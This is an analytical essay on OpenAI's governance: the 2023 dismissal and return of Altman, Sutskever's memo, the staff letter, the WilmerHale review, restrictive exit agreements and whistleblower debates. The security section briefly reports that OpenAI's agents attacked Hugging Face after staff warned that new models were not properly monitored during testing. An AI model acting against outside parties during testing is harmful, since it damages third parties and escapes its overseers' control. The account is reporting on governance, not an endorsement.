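Sutskever kept silent mainly because he thought speaking up was futile. Fear seems to have played a smaller part. When lawyers asked whether he had worried about losing his equity on the weekend after the dismissal, he said no. But if a director and chief scientist saw no point in raising the subject with the rest of the board for a year, a junior researcher would have had even less reason to try. His account also shows how a board's membership affects what it hears. In autumn 2023, he judged it worthwhile to speak to the other directors because some of their colleagues had left, not because the board had asked a better question or opened a new channel.

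The outside directors were not well placed to notice problems themselves. Sutskever said he had not interacted with Toner very often that year, and that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's premises about as often as the board met. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that a starting point for the dismissal was Sutskever getting in touch to confide some of his concerns.

Most of the important conversations took place in October 2023. Toner says two executives "suddenly" began describing experiences they had not felt comfortable sharing before. They told the directors that they could not trust Altman, that he was creating a toxic atmosphere, and that he was not the right person to lead the company to AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people in every area. They used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots and other documents. They saw no point in giving him feedback because they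 did not believe he could or would change. Toner did not name the two in 2024, but in her trial testimony she said that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, so she almost certainly meant them.

Toner also complained that the executives had "since tried to kinda minimize what they told us". Transformer takes this to refer to Murati, who played down her concerns after The New York Times reported that those concerns had helped bring about the dismissal. In testimony two years later, Murati stood by her criticisms and said that Altman had sometimes deceived her, had undermined her, and would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. But she called her concerns "completely management related", said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

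Someone can consistently believe that a chief executive is untruthful and that dismissing him would be worse than keeping him. Murati's testimony is harder to reconcile with Toner's claim that Murati and Sutskever had both told the board he was the wrong person for the job. Either Murati changed her mind as the company began to collapse, or one of the two women has misremembered how strongly Murati spoke. The phrase "psychological abuse" also comes from Toner's account of private conversations. Sutskever has not retreated in the same way. He said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal, but he testified that the memo gave his honest view at the time and that he had thought termination was appropriate.

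### Sutskever's memo

After Sutskever talked to the three outside directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo. It opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

Sutskever sent the memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. When lawyers asked what he thought would happen if it did, he said only that it was "a generalized concern". He did not send it to the full board, which included Altman and Brockman. Asked why Altman had not received a copy, he said that if Altman had learned of the discussions "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner gave the same reason for the directors' secrecy, saying they expected Altman to do everything in his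 power to stop them if he had any idea what they were considering.

Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Several of the memo's claims also came from her, and she had heard some of them secondhand.

| What the memo alleged | Where Sutskever got it | What he did to check |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported to Murati what Kwon thought about safety review of a model | Murati's screenshots | Did not ask Kwon |
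| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive | Did not ask Lightcap |
| Brockman left an earlier employer on bad terms | Murati | Did not ask Brockman |
| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati for her criticism | Murati's material | Did not ask Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between them |
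| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience | Had no need to |

Sutskever said that he "fully believed" what Murati told him and that it had not occurred to him to ask the others. At least one of the claims might have looked different if he had asked them. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, wrote publicly in May 2024 that the firm had not fired Altman, only asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI.

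Second-hand claims can still be true, and Murati has now told the story about the safety review under oath, from her own knowledge. Some of the screenshots also showed people's own words, including texts between Altman and Brockman, which the directors could judge for themselves. But the memo's account of the safety review was incomplete. Sutskever did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had eventually gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed that, though he thought at the time that he knew. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. He also said that nothing he had learned since had changed his view.

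The directors could have done some of that investigating themselves. The memo named people they might want to talk to, including senior researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up and recalled no discussion with other directors about doing so. He described the process as rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

### Warnings about security

Staff also brought the board concerns about security, which had little to do with Altman's character. Five people familiar with OpenAI's security told Reuters, in a November 2026 account carried by The Indian Express, that some employees had begun warning about lax security before ChatGPT's launch and had taken their concerns to top leaders and the directors. Most of the company's code sat in a single repository, so anyone who could read it could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to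 their own work. Research documents were spread across GitHub and Slack. Three of the five also said the company had not regularly reviewed its internal tools for security, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models.

Some of these employees concluded from the response that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is one of the world's most targeted organisations, invests heavily in protecting itself, and had recently shown its programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". OpenAI also said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One source said that in August 2026 the executive in charge of a new security initiative moved a quarter of the company's production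 engineers onto security work. This was nearly four years after the first warnings and a few weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The Reuters account is the clearest support for the idea that boards hear about problems and fail to act, but it is incomplete. Its sources describe what staff thought of management, but not which directors heard the warnings, how detailed the warnings were, or whether the directors pressed executives about them. Directors who asked Altman and were reassured would have been in the position Toner describes, depending on the person they were supposed to oversee. Few of them stayed long enough to follow up. Of the people on the board when ChatGPT launched, only D'Angelo kept his seat through November 2023, and Altman returned to the board in March 2024. Anyone who had told the other directors about a weakness had to start again with their successors.

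The people who raised security concerns seem to have been less reluctant than Murati and Sutskever to go to the board. In 2023, for example, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sent some directors a memo on Chinese espionage. This difference would make sense if the risk of speaking up depends on the subject. A complaint about the chief executive's honesty accuses one named person, whereas an employee who says that the code is too widely accessible accuses nobody in particular and can say the same thing to a manager, an executive and a director.

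More recent warnings apparently got no further than executives. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed senior leaders to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report, says executives told them the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. At least two employees evidently took the early signs of trouble seriously, although a chronology assembled by OpenAI's critics describes staff as treating those signs as minor. If the two had also written to the Safety and Security Committee, its members could have asked about monitoring before the attack.

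### How well the private route worked

The directors learned things informally that were in no official report. No executive would have written in a board paper that the chief executive had misquoted the company's lawyer. If Hagey is right, directors also learned of the Indian test from a hallway conversation. But they heard most of the serious allegations about Altman only in October 2023, though Murati had set out her complaints about his management in September 2022. They then had about six weeks to decide, and they signed the papers dismissing him on 16 November, a day before the announcement.

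The directors' information came through very few people, and the two main sources were not independent. Suppose directors think there is a 30% chance that a chief executive is seriously dishonest, and each independent witness who says so should triple the odds. One witness raises the estimate to 56%, and a second raises it to 79%. If the second is repeating what the first told him, the estimate should stay at 56%. OpenAI's directors were between these two cases, since Sutskever had experiences of his own but took most of his documents from Murati.

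Two senior executives could tell the directors a lot about Altman but very little about the rest of the company. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal. Within days, nearly all of them had signed the letter demanding Altman's return. A director who had talked regularly to twenty people at different levels might have predicted this, or at least found out whether other employees had similar experiences with Altman.

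When staff and investors demanded reasons, the directors could not point to the people who had supplied them. Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive, would not describe her own role, and Toner testified that she seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the board had been a significant factor. Murati wanted the directors to legitimise their decision before she would lead the company. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way things would go and did not realise that she could have legitimised the decision herself. Murati was the first to sign the staff letter, and Sutskever signed it too.

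Murati had her own reasons for not backing the directors. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", and by then she was trying to keep its researchers from leaving for rivals. She may never have agreed to let the directors rely on her publicly. If they wanted her support, they should have asked before the vote, when they could still have reconsidered if she refused. Because they kept the plan secret, they voted to dismiss Altman without knowing whether their main source would support them publicly.

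A formal investigation would have fixed several of these problems. An outside investigator could have interviewed Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon, put the allegations to Altman and written findings that the directors could cite without naming anyone. The law firm that later reviewed the dismissal did much of this work, and criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry. But in autumn 2023 an inquiry would have alerted Altman and Brockman, and Toner and Sutskever were both sure that Altman would then have shut it down.

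Nobody can test that belief now, but the texts between Altman and Murati that became trial exhibits offer a little evidence against it. In the early hours of Monday 20 November, after Murati told him things looked very bad, he asked what the directors wanted. "i'm still willing to just walk away if that helps," he wrote, according to Field. But by then Microsoft had taken his side and the staff letter was ready to send.

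## What the staff letter of November 2023 and the later review showed

OpenAI's employees knew very little about why the directors had dismissed Altman. In a public statement on Friday 17 November 2023, the directors accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board, and they told employees little more. At a hastily called staff meeting that day, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", as Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues report from a transcript. Some of those present were thinking about recent internal arguments about AI safety.

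Before anyone had organised a protest, Brockman resigned, as did Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, two of the leading researchers on GPT-4, and most employees, including Murati, posted messages of support for Altman online. The posts appeared on Saturday night, according to *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter written that weekend.

The executives also met the directors and, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent. Her answer was defensible, since the charity's duty was to humanity and not to the company, but it was a terrible thing to tell people who were about to lose their jobs. The staff letter quoted her answer back to the board.

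On Sunday Altman came to the office for talks. The directors turned him down and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive in place of Murati. Microsoft then promised jobs in a new research subsidiary to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them.

### The letter and the count

The letter came out on Monday 20 November. Its signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft "imminently" unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They also wanted new independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor and the former director Will Hurd, according to Mobile World Live's *OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus*. They called the board "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", as quoted in the Sun Journal, and complained that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests.

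The letter did not name its drafters, but the extracts in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* describe negotiations that ordinary employees did not attend, including the leadership team's proposal that the directors resign. So at least one executive probably helped write it or briefed the people who did.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed the letter, according to people with direct knowledge who spoke to the Financial Times. The Irish Times carried the report on 21 November as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). That is 97% of employees, slightly more than the usually quoted 95%, and leaves 23 who did not sign. Other outlets gave lower numbers, mostly because they counted earlier in the day. Vance, Ludlow and Savov reported about 600 in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*, and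 Good Morning America reported at least 725 in *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Most of these reports treat 770 as an approximate headcount, so the percentage could be off by a point or so.

### Why Murati and Sutskever signed

Murati and Sutskever had supplied most of the board's case against Altman, and both signed the staff letter early. Brad Lightcap, an executive whom Sutskever's memo had cited secondhand, also signed early, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* (2023).

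Murati's signature is the easier one to explain. She feared that OpenAI would collapse, and the directors had replaced her as interim chief executive after she tried to rehire Altman.

Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and had thought it appropriate. Staff increasingly pressed him over the weekend to change sides, according to the Financial Times' sources. On Monday he apologised on social media and signed the letter. The strength of the staff's reaction had surprised him, and he testified that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed was "definitely" not consistent with its mission at that point.

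Sutskever also testified that, over the weekend, the board discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was "very unhappy" about it, while the other directors were a lot more supportive. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach, and the talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles. This is one participant's recollection two years later. If it is accurate, by Monday he was choosing between Altman's return and a future for the company that he did not want, so we can infer little from his signature about whether he still believed his own memo.

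About 740 people judged the dismissal without seeing the case for it. Staff were demanding written evidence, which two of the signers had already given the directors. Those two signatures probably misled their colleagues, because an employee who saw both names on the letter could reasonably have concluded that no serious evidence existed.

### Support or pressure

The 97% of staff who signed the letter may have done so because they wanted Altman back and were furious that the board would not explain itself, or many may have signed largely because of money and fear of standing out.

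The share of staff who signed doesn't show how many sincerely supported Altman. It would be 97% if 90% of staff sincerely supported him and 70% of the others signed for other reasons, and also if 70% sincerely supported him and 90% of the others signed for other reasons.

Employees stood to make a lot of money from a tender offer in which Thrive Capital, an investment firm, and possibly others would buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. At that price, a 0.01% stake was worth $8.6 million. The offer was due to close in early December, and the buyers had not yet wired the money. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive was also leading the investors' efforts to bring him back, so the firm that was about to make many employees rich wanted the same outcome as the employees who signed the letter.

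Microsoft's job offer made the threat to resign believable, because the directors could no longer assume that people would hesitate to leave without another job. But few employees seem to have wanted to take it. Current and former staff later told Business Insider that the threat was a bluff to get Altman back, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI employees did not want to work for Microsoft*. They thought Microsoft was slow and bureaucratic, and they would have lost the chance to cash in their shares by moving there, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023).

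On Monday night the directors were reportedly prepared to test whether employees would quit. They may have been right to doubt that staff would move to Microsoft, but employees had other options. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' pay, and other recruiters did the same with less publicity. Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, described the competition for staff as a feeding frenzy. If the board had refused the employees' demands, it could still have lost its best researchers to several companies at once.

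These offers also complicate the claim that staff signed out of fear. An OpenAI researcher who refused to sign and later lost their job could have found another within days, though their shares would have been harder to replace.

The order in which people signed the letter, what they said in private, and what they did afterwards could help to distinguish support from pressure to sign.

Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported that around 500 people, including several executives, had signed the letter by the time it became public. The journalist Kara Swisher put the number at 505. If the headcount was 770, 265 people had not yet signed, and 242 of them did so by the end of the day. Anyone who had still not signed by the evening was one of only 23, while some of the company's most senior people had signed.

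Pressure of that kind grows as more people sign a letter, so it explains the last 200 signatures better than the first 500. But many of the later signatories may just have been asleep when colleagues first circulated the letter. The public accounts give totals and a few senior names, not the order in which everyone else signed.

Private statements support both readings. Some of the employees who spoke to Business Insider called the Microsoft threat a bluff and said they had felt pressure to sign. Their accounts were anonymous and came from a small part of the workforce, and someone who later regrets signing has a reason to remember being pushed. Toner's claim that staff were afraid of Altman is consistent with these accounts. At the time, a commenter in *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, offered the same explanation, arguing that nobody would want to be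 on a short public list of people who don't like the boss. The commenter admitted to having no data on OpenAI.

Later departures are the weakest evidence. Seven months after the letter, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described most employees as apparently content and jobs at the company as highly sought after, alongside a growing number of dissenters. Sutskever left in May 2024, but he testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Once they had sold their shares, employees might well have left whether they had signed the letter reluctantly or enthusiastically.

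The strongest evidence that staff sincerely supported Altman comes from before the letter. Pachocki and Sidor resigned before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and before the tender offer had paid out. Resigning was expensive, so they are unlikely to have done it to avoid embarrassment. They were not typical, since both had worked closely with the departing leaders, but the messages on Saturday night came from a much larger group. Most of the staff probably wanted Altman back, and money and social pressure probably turned a large majority into near-unanimity. The 2026 petition for slower AI development, which ran against its signatories' financial interests, came nowhere near unanimity.

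None of this bears on whether Altman had misled his directors. Staff could judge what he was like to work for and whether the company would survive without him, but most of them could not have known what he had told the board.

### The return and the review

The directors agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November, four days after dismissing him. Taylor became chair of a three-person board with the economist Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, who stayed on from the old board. Altman formally resumed his job on 29 November without a board seat, and announced that Sutskever would no longer be a director, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. Anyone with a complaint about Altman now had to take it to a board whose chair had been proposed in the staff letter calling for Altman's return.

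Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee a review of what had happened. After interviewing several law firms, they retained WilmerHale on 8 December, with the lawyers Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin in charge, according to Taylor's update published by OpenAI (2023). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* noted that the firm was itself recovering from embarrassment over how it had prepared two university presidents for a congressional hearing. In the same article Simon Gaugush, a lawyer at Carlton Fields speaking as an outsider before there were any findings, said the review felt "more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees.

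The review took three months. WilmerHale conducted "dozens" of interviews, with former directors, executives, the old board's advisers and other witnesses, and examined more than 30,000 documents. It looked at the issues that people had raised with the old board and at others that it identified itself. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary, from which four findings matter here:

- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the dismissal, which did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners.
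- The board's public statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The directors acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and did not foresee that they would destabilise the company.
- They acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Each side could take something from the review's findings. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The directors' statement had accused Altman of a lack of candour that hindered their work. The review found that the statement accurately gave their reasons, which means they believed the accusation but doesn't establish that it was true. The review also found that Altman's conduct did not require the board to remove him. Very little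 conduct does require a board to dismiss a chief executive, so a board can have good grounds for a dismissal that isn't required.

The summary also leaves open why trust broke down. A board can lose trust in a chief executive because he lied, or through misunderstanding or dislike even if he was honest. The summary does not address the startup fund, or whether Altman gave the directors false information about safety approvals or misreported McCauley's opinion of Toner. An investigator with 30,000 documents could probably have reached a view on these factual questions, and WilmerHale may have done so in private.

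It is unclear whether the firm wrote its conclusions down. OODA Loop describes a report that the lawyers submitted and OpenAI declined to publish. According to Tech Brew, which summarises a New Yorker investigation of Altman, the inquiry never produced a written report. OpenAI says in its summary that WilmerHale briefed the committee several times, which is consistent with either account. Companies often prefer oral findings because someone suing them could obtain a written report. But if there was no written report, directors who joined later, including the three whom the board elected when it announced the results, would have had to rely on Taylor's and Summers' recollections.

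### What staff could safely tell the lawyers

OpenAI thanked its employees for their help and said that "many" had cooperated, but gave no figures for how many cooperated or declined. Employees who feared Altman had good reasons to decline.

Lawyers who conduct an internal review represent the company, not the people they interview. Since *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), American courts have recognized that these interviews can be confidential, but the confidentiality belongs to the company. Lawyers therefore usually begin by warning employees that the company can later choose to disclose what they say. At OpenAI the committee, not Altman, supervised the lawyers, which gave employees real protection. But a junior employee would have had to trust two directors who had arrived weeks earlier to keep a secret from the chief executive they had just helped to reinstate. OpenAI announced its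 anonymous hotline only when the review was over.

Almost every current employee had also signed the letter, so telling the lawyers in January that Altman had lied would have meant contradicting their own public demand in November for his return. Some may have changed their minds, or signed while believing he was dishonest, as Murati apparently did. That would still be an uncomfortable position for a witness, and a sceptical interviewer could ask why they had signed.

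The size of the inquiry also limited what it could discover. Suppose ten of the 770 employees had seen something serious and the lawyers interviewed 40 ordinary employees at random. The chance of reaching at least one of the ten would be about 42%. If each of the ten had only a 50% chance of speaking frankly, the chance of hearing about the problem would fall to about 23%. Lawyers don't pick witnesses at random, and emails and messages can lead them to the right people, but these records help much less when the misconduct was a remark in a meeting or a private threat that nobody wrote down.

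### A review after the leader has returned

A later inquiry has some advantages over a board acting in a hurry. WilmerHale had three months, access to the company's files and no need to work in secret. It could question people on both sides, including former directors who no longer depended on OpenAI. The chief executive's return also could not affect documents written before the dispute. A review like this should therefore be reliable on who decided what, when, and with what advice, and WilmerHale's criticism of the old board's process is probably its most solid finding.

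The review is much less reliable on whether people are afraid of the chief executive, because the witnesses who could answer that still work for him. If they are afraid, they are likely not to say so.

The committee also had little freedom to act on bad news. It recommended that the full board endorse the decision of 21 November to rehire Altman. If Taylor and Summers had recommended the opposite, they would have risked another revolt by the same employees and investors, this time with Altman back at the company. They might have taken that risk over fraud, but it is hard to imagine them taking it over a pattern of misleading colleagues. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence, but that he had been too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

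The public learned more from Musk's lawsuit than from the review, because witnesses testified under oath and the court released much of their testimony. WilmerHale may well have heard the same things from the same people. But Murati was still Altman's chief technology officer when the firm conducted its interviews. By the time she told the jury that he had not always told her the truth, she had been running her own company for more than a year.

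## Exit agreements, equity and confidentiality

Murati and Sutskever described Altman's conduct when lawyers questioned them under oath. Most people who leave a lab never testify, and until May 2024 many of those leaving OpenAI promised in writing never to criticise it.

A contract can keep people quiet without anyone threatening them. An employee reads a clause, works out what they might lose by breaking it, and avoids the subject from then on. This can happen without any manager knowing what the employee would have said. If the contract is also secret, colleagues, journalists and directors can't take it into account when they interpret the employee's silence.

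### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

OpenAI paid its staff largely in "units", rights to a share of its future profits, which vested in stages as employees worked there over several years. Most people think of vested units as theirs, like salary they have already been paid. Many companies give departing staff severance pay in exchange for signing a general release, a promise not to sue over anything that happened in the job. OpenAI instead offered to let people who signed a release keep the units that had already vested.

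Mowshowitz (2024), in *OpenAI Fallout*, went through the exit papers that the journalist Kelsey Piper had obtained for Vox. *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main clauses. The process ran roughly like this:

1. A letter told the departing employee to sign a release within 60 days in order to keep any vested units.
2. The release went well beyond a promise not to sue. The employee also agreed, with no end date, not to make disparaging statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".
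3. The employee agreed to keep the terms "completely confidential", and so could not tell anyone that a ban on criticism existed.
4. Anyone who broke these promises was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.
5. In at least two cases the papers expired after seven days, despite the 60 days in the letter. When one employee asked for another week to review them, the company refused at first.

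Some of the wording was also vague. Employees promised not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors. According to the LessWrong post, this forbade almost anything that might reduce the company's value, while Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it only stopped people from stealing business relationships. An employee with a week to decide and no lawyer would have had to guess which reading was right, and whether an OpenAI director counted as a "third party".

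After one departing employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and said instead that he would be unable to sell them in future tender offers. OpenAI was private, so tender offers were practically the only way to turn units into money. A company can therefore keep someone out of every sale and still truthfully say it has never taken that person's equity.

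CNBC found that in at least two tender offers, former employees were already limited to selling $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. The company could also buy back a former employee's units at "fair market value" whenever it liked. Staff had been told to report that value to the tax authorities as $0 when they received the units, and some worried that OpenAI might one day buy the units back for $0. OpenAI said it had never done so. That June it reportedly gave current and former staff the same limit on sales.

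The threat to equity also applied to current employees. Hilton said that, under the agreements staff signed on joining, they could lose their vested equity if OpenAI dismissed them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. An employee who took a concern outside the company therefore risked losing years of past pay as well as the job.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and Altman's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He said that in 2023 he told chief executive Sam Altman the company should "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed.

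Kokotajlo told OpenAI that he could not sign the exit papers because he thought the policy was unethical. He estimated that the equity at stake was "about 85 percent" of his family's net worth, according to Engadget's *Sam Altman is ‘embarrassed’ that OpenAI threatened to revoke equity* (2024). Press reports later valued it at about $1.7 million, which would put the family's wealth at around $2 million. Because he hadn't signed, he was free to talk about the agreement. Mowshowitz's claim that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed is probably too strong, since the LessWrong post lists three other former employees who were not bound, either because they had refused or because OpenAI never gave them the agreement.

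Vox published its first report on 17 May. Altman replied the next day that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. In his apology, he called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI and wrote, "I did not know this was happening and I should have" (Davies, 2024, *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked*).

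Within days Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement. Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, the head of personnel, had signed the letter with the 60-day condition. On 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the founding papers of the company that held employees' equity. These allowed OpenAI to cancel the vested units of people who did not sign a release, reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero, and choose who could take part in tender offers. Kwon told staff that the cancellation term dated from 2019.

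Altman may not have read what he signed, since chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. The founding papers also don't show that he knew about the seven-day deadlines or the wording of the ban on criticism. But the papers he signed did contain a term allowing OpenAI to cancel equity, the kind of term he apologised for. Mowshowitz argues that lawyers would not include so unusual a term without executives knowing. He also notes that Lightcap signed papers with the old language as late as 29 April 2024, which was after the company says it noticed the problem.

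In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, told a court that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement", Fortune (2025) reports. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, and his declaration supported Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so his account needs some caution. The documents are stronger evidence, and they suggest that Altman at least had every opportunity to know about these terms. If he didn't know, OpenAI used them for about five years without its chief executive noticing, and directors who relied on him for information had little chance of hearing about them.

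### Letting people speak

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). A mutual clause also bars the company from criticising the employee, and usually only senior people can negotiate one. Piper believed that Sutskever had one and that the former OpenAI executives who founded Anthropic probably did too, so the exception may have covered several of the people who knew OpenAI's leaders best.

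The release was less clear than it sounded. In some emails, OpenAI said only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, pointed out that the agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. Jeremy Schlatter, an early employee, wanted to announce his release but realised he was still forbidden to mention the clause, and had to ask the personnel department for permission. Piper was nevertheless confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the terms widely, because the roughly half a dozen former employees she had spoken to beforehand all later told her they were free of them.

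If the clause had been the main reason former staff stayed quiet, many should have started talking. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but at the time of its count only five had publicly confirmed their release. It suggested that anyone who was not bound should say so, which would make the silence of the others easier to interpret. Seven former OpenAI employees, two of them anonymous, signed the Right to Warn letter on 4 June, just over 1% of 500.

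Barnes's account may explain why there were so few. She had signed the agreement and sold her equity, and she did not recall worrying about financial penalties. In her experience, confidentiality rules mattered more because they already forbade any criticism based on what someone had seen inside a lab. She also described informal pressure, such as labs being less willing to collaborate with a critic or making life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. Many researchers also preferred to be seen as neutral experts. The clause probably silenced some people, but removing it left these other reasons in place.

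Mowshowitz suggests that Altman's dismissal might have lasted if former employees had been free to speak in November 2023. They could have given staff the examples that the directors withheld. But the two people who knew most, Murati and Sutskever, still worked at OpenAI and signed the letter supporting him anyway, so hearing from a few former colleagues might not have changed many minds.

### How the labs answered the Right to Warn letter

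The letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* requested four commitments. The last, not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed, caused the most argument. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member of that committee until September 2024, so until then it was a poor place to send a complaint about him. Google declined to comment to The New York Times. No lab appears to have accepted all four requests as written.

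Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, objected to the fourth. He argued that lab leaders had long let staff warn publicly about AI as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. If safety staff claimed a right to reveal it on their own judgement, he said, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. That would be bad for boards too, since the people most likely to raise an alarm would know less.

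Amanda Askell, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that colleagues there asked for her views on launches even though she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. The signatories had also limited their request more than Achiam acknowledged. They accepted that people should try an adequate anonymous process first, though employees would still have had to decide for themselves when that process had failed. Mowshowitz, who supported the first three requests, thought the fourth went too far. He doubted that any promise not to retaliate would be credible, and he expected the threat of leaks to do a lot of damage. He preferred that someone facing a real emergency break the rules and accept the consequences, which few employees seem likely to do.

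### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a law firm's press release, announced the complaint after The Washington Post obtained it from someone in Congress. The whistleblowers alleged that the agreements discouraged staff from reporting to federal authorities and made them give up the rewards that the SEC pays for useful tips. Federal rules forbid companies, including private ones, from obstructing such reports. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements in which employees waived those rewards.

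OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to report and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office shared the whistleblowers' letter with the press, said that OpenAI's practices appeared to have "a chilling effect on whistleblowers' right to speak up", according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley then wrote to the company and, in 2025, introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. Warren and Trahan (2024), two other members of Congress, cited the exit terms in a letter to Altman.

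The SEC does not seem to have announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint. Even a fine would have helped only some employees, because the rule protects reports of possible securities violations. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous usually has no such violation to report unless the company has also misled investors about the danger.

### Anthropic's version

While OpenAI was apologising, some former Anthropic employees were also bound by secret non-disparagement agreements. One was Neel Nanda, the only current lab employee to sign the Right to Warn letter by name. He explained in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months and received a cash payment for signing an agreement whose "terms and existence" he had to keep confidential. When he signed the letter, which called on labs to give up non-disparagement clauses, he therefore could not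 mention his own.

After others raised the issue publicly, the co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had put such terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing them since 1 June 2024 and would not enforce old ones against anyone raising safety concerns. He also said former employees were free to disclose that they had signed, though he at first described some earlier agreements as "unclear" on this. Nanda's agreement clearly made its own existence confidential. Anthropic said it would still honour mutual agreements.

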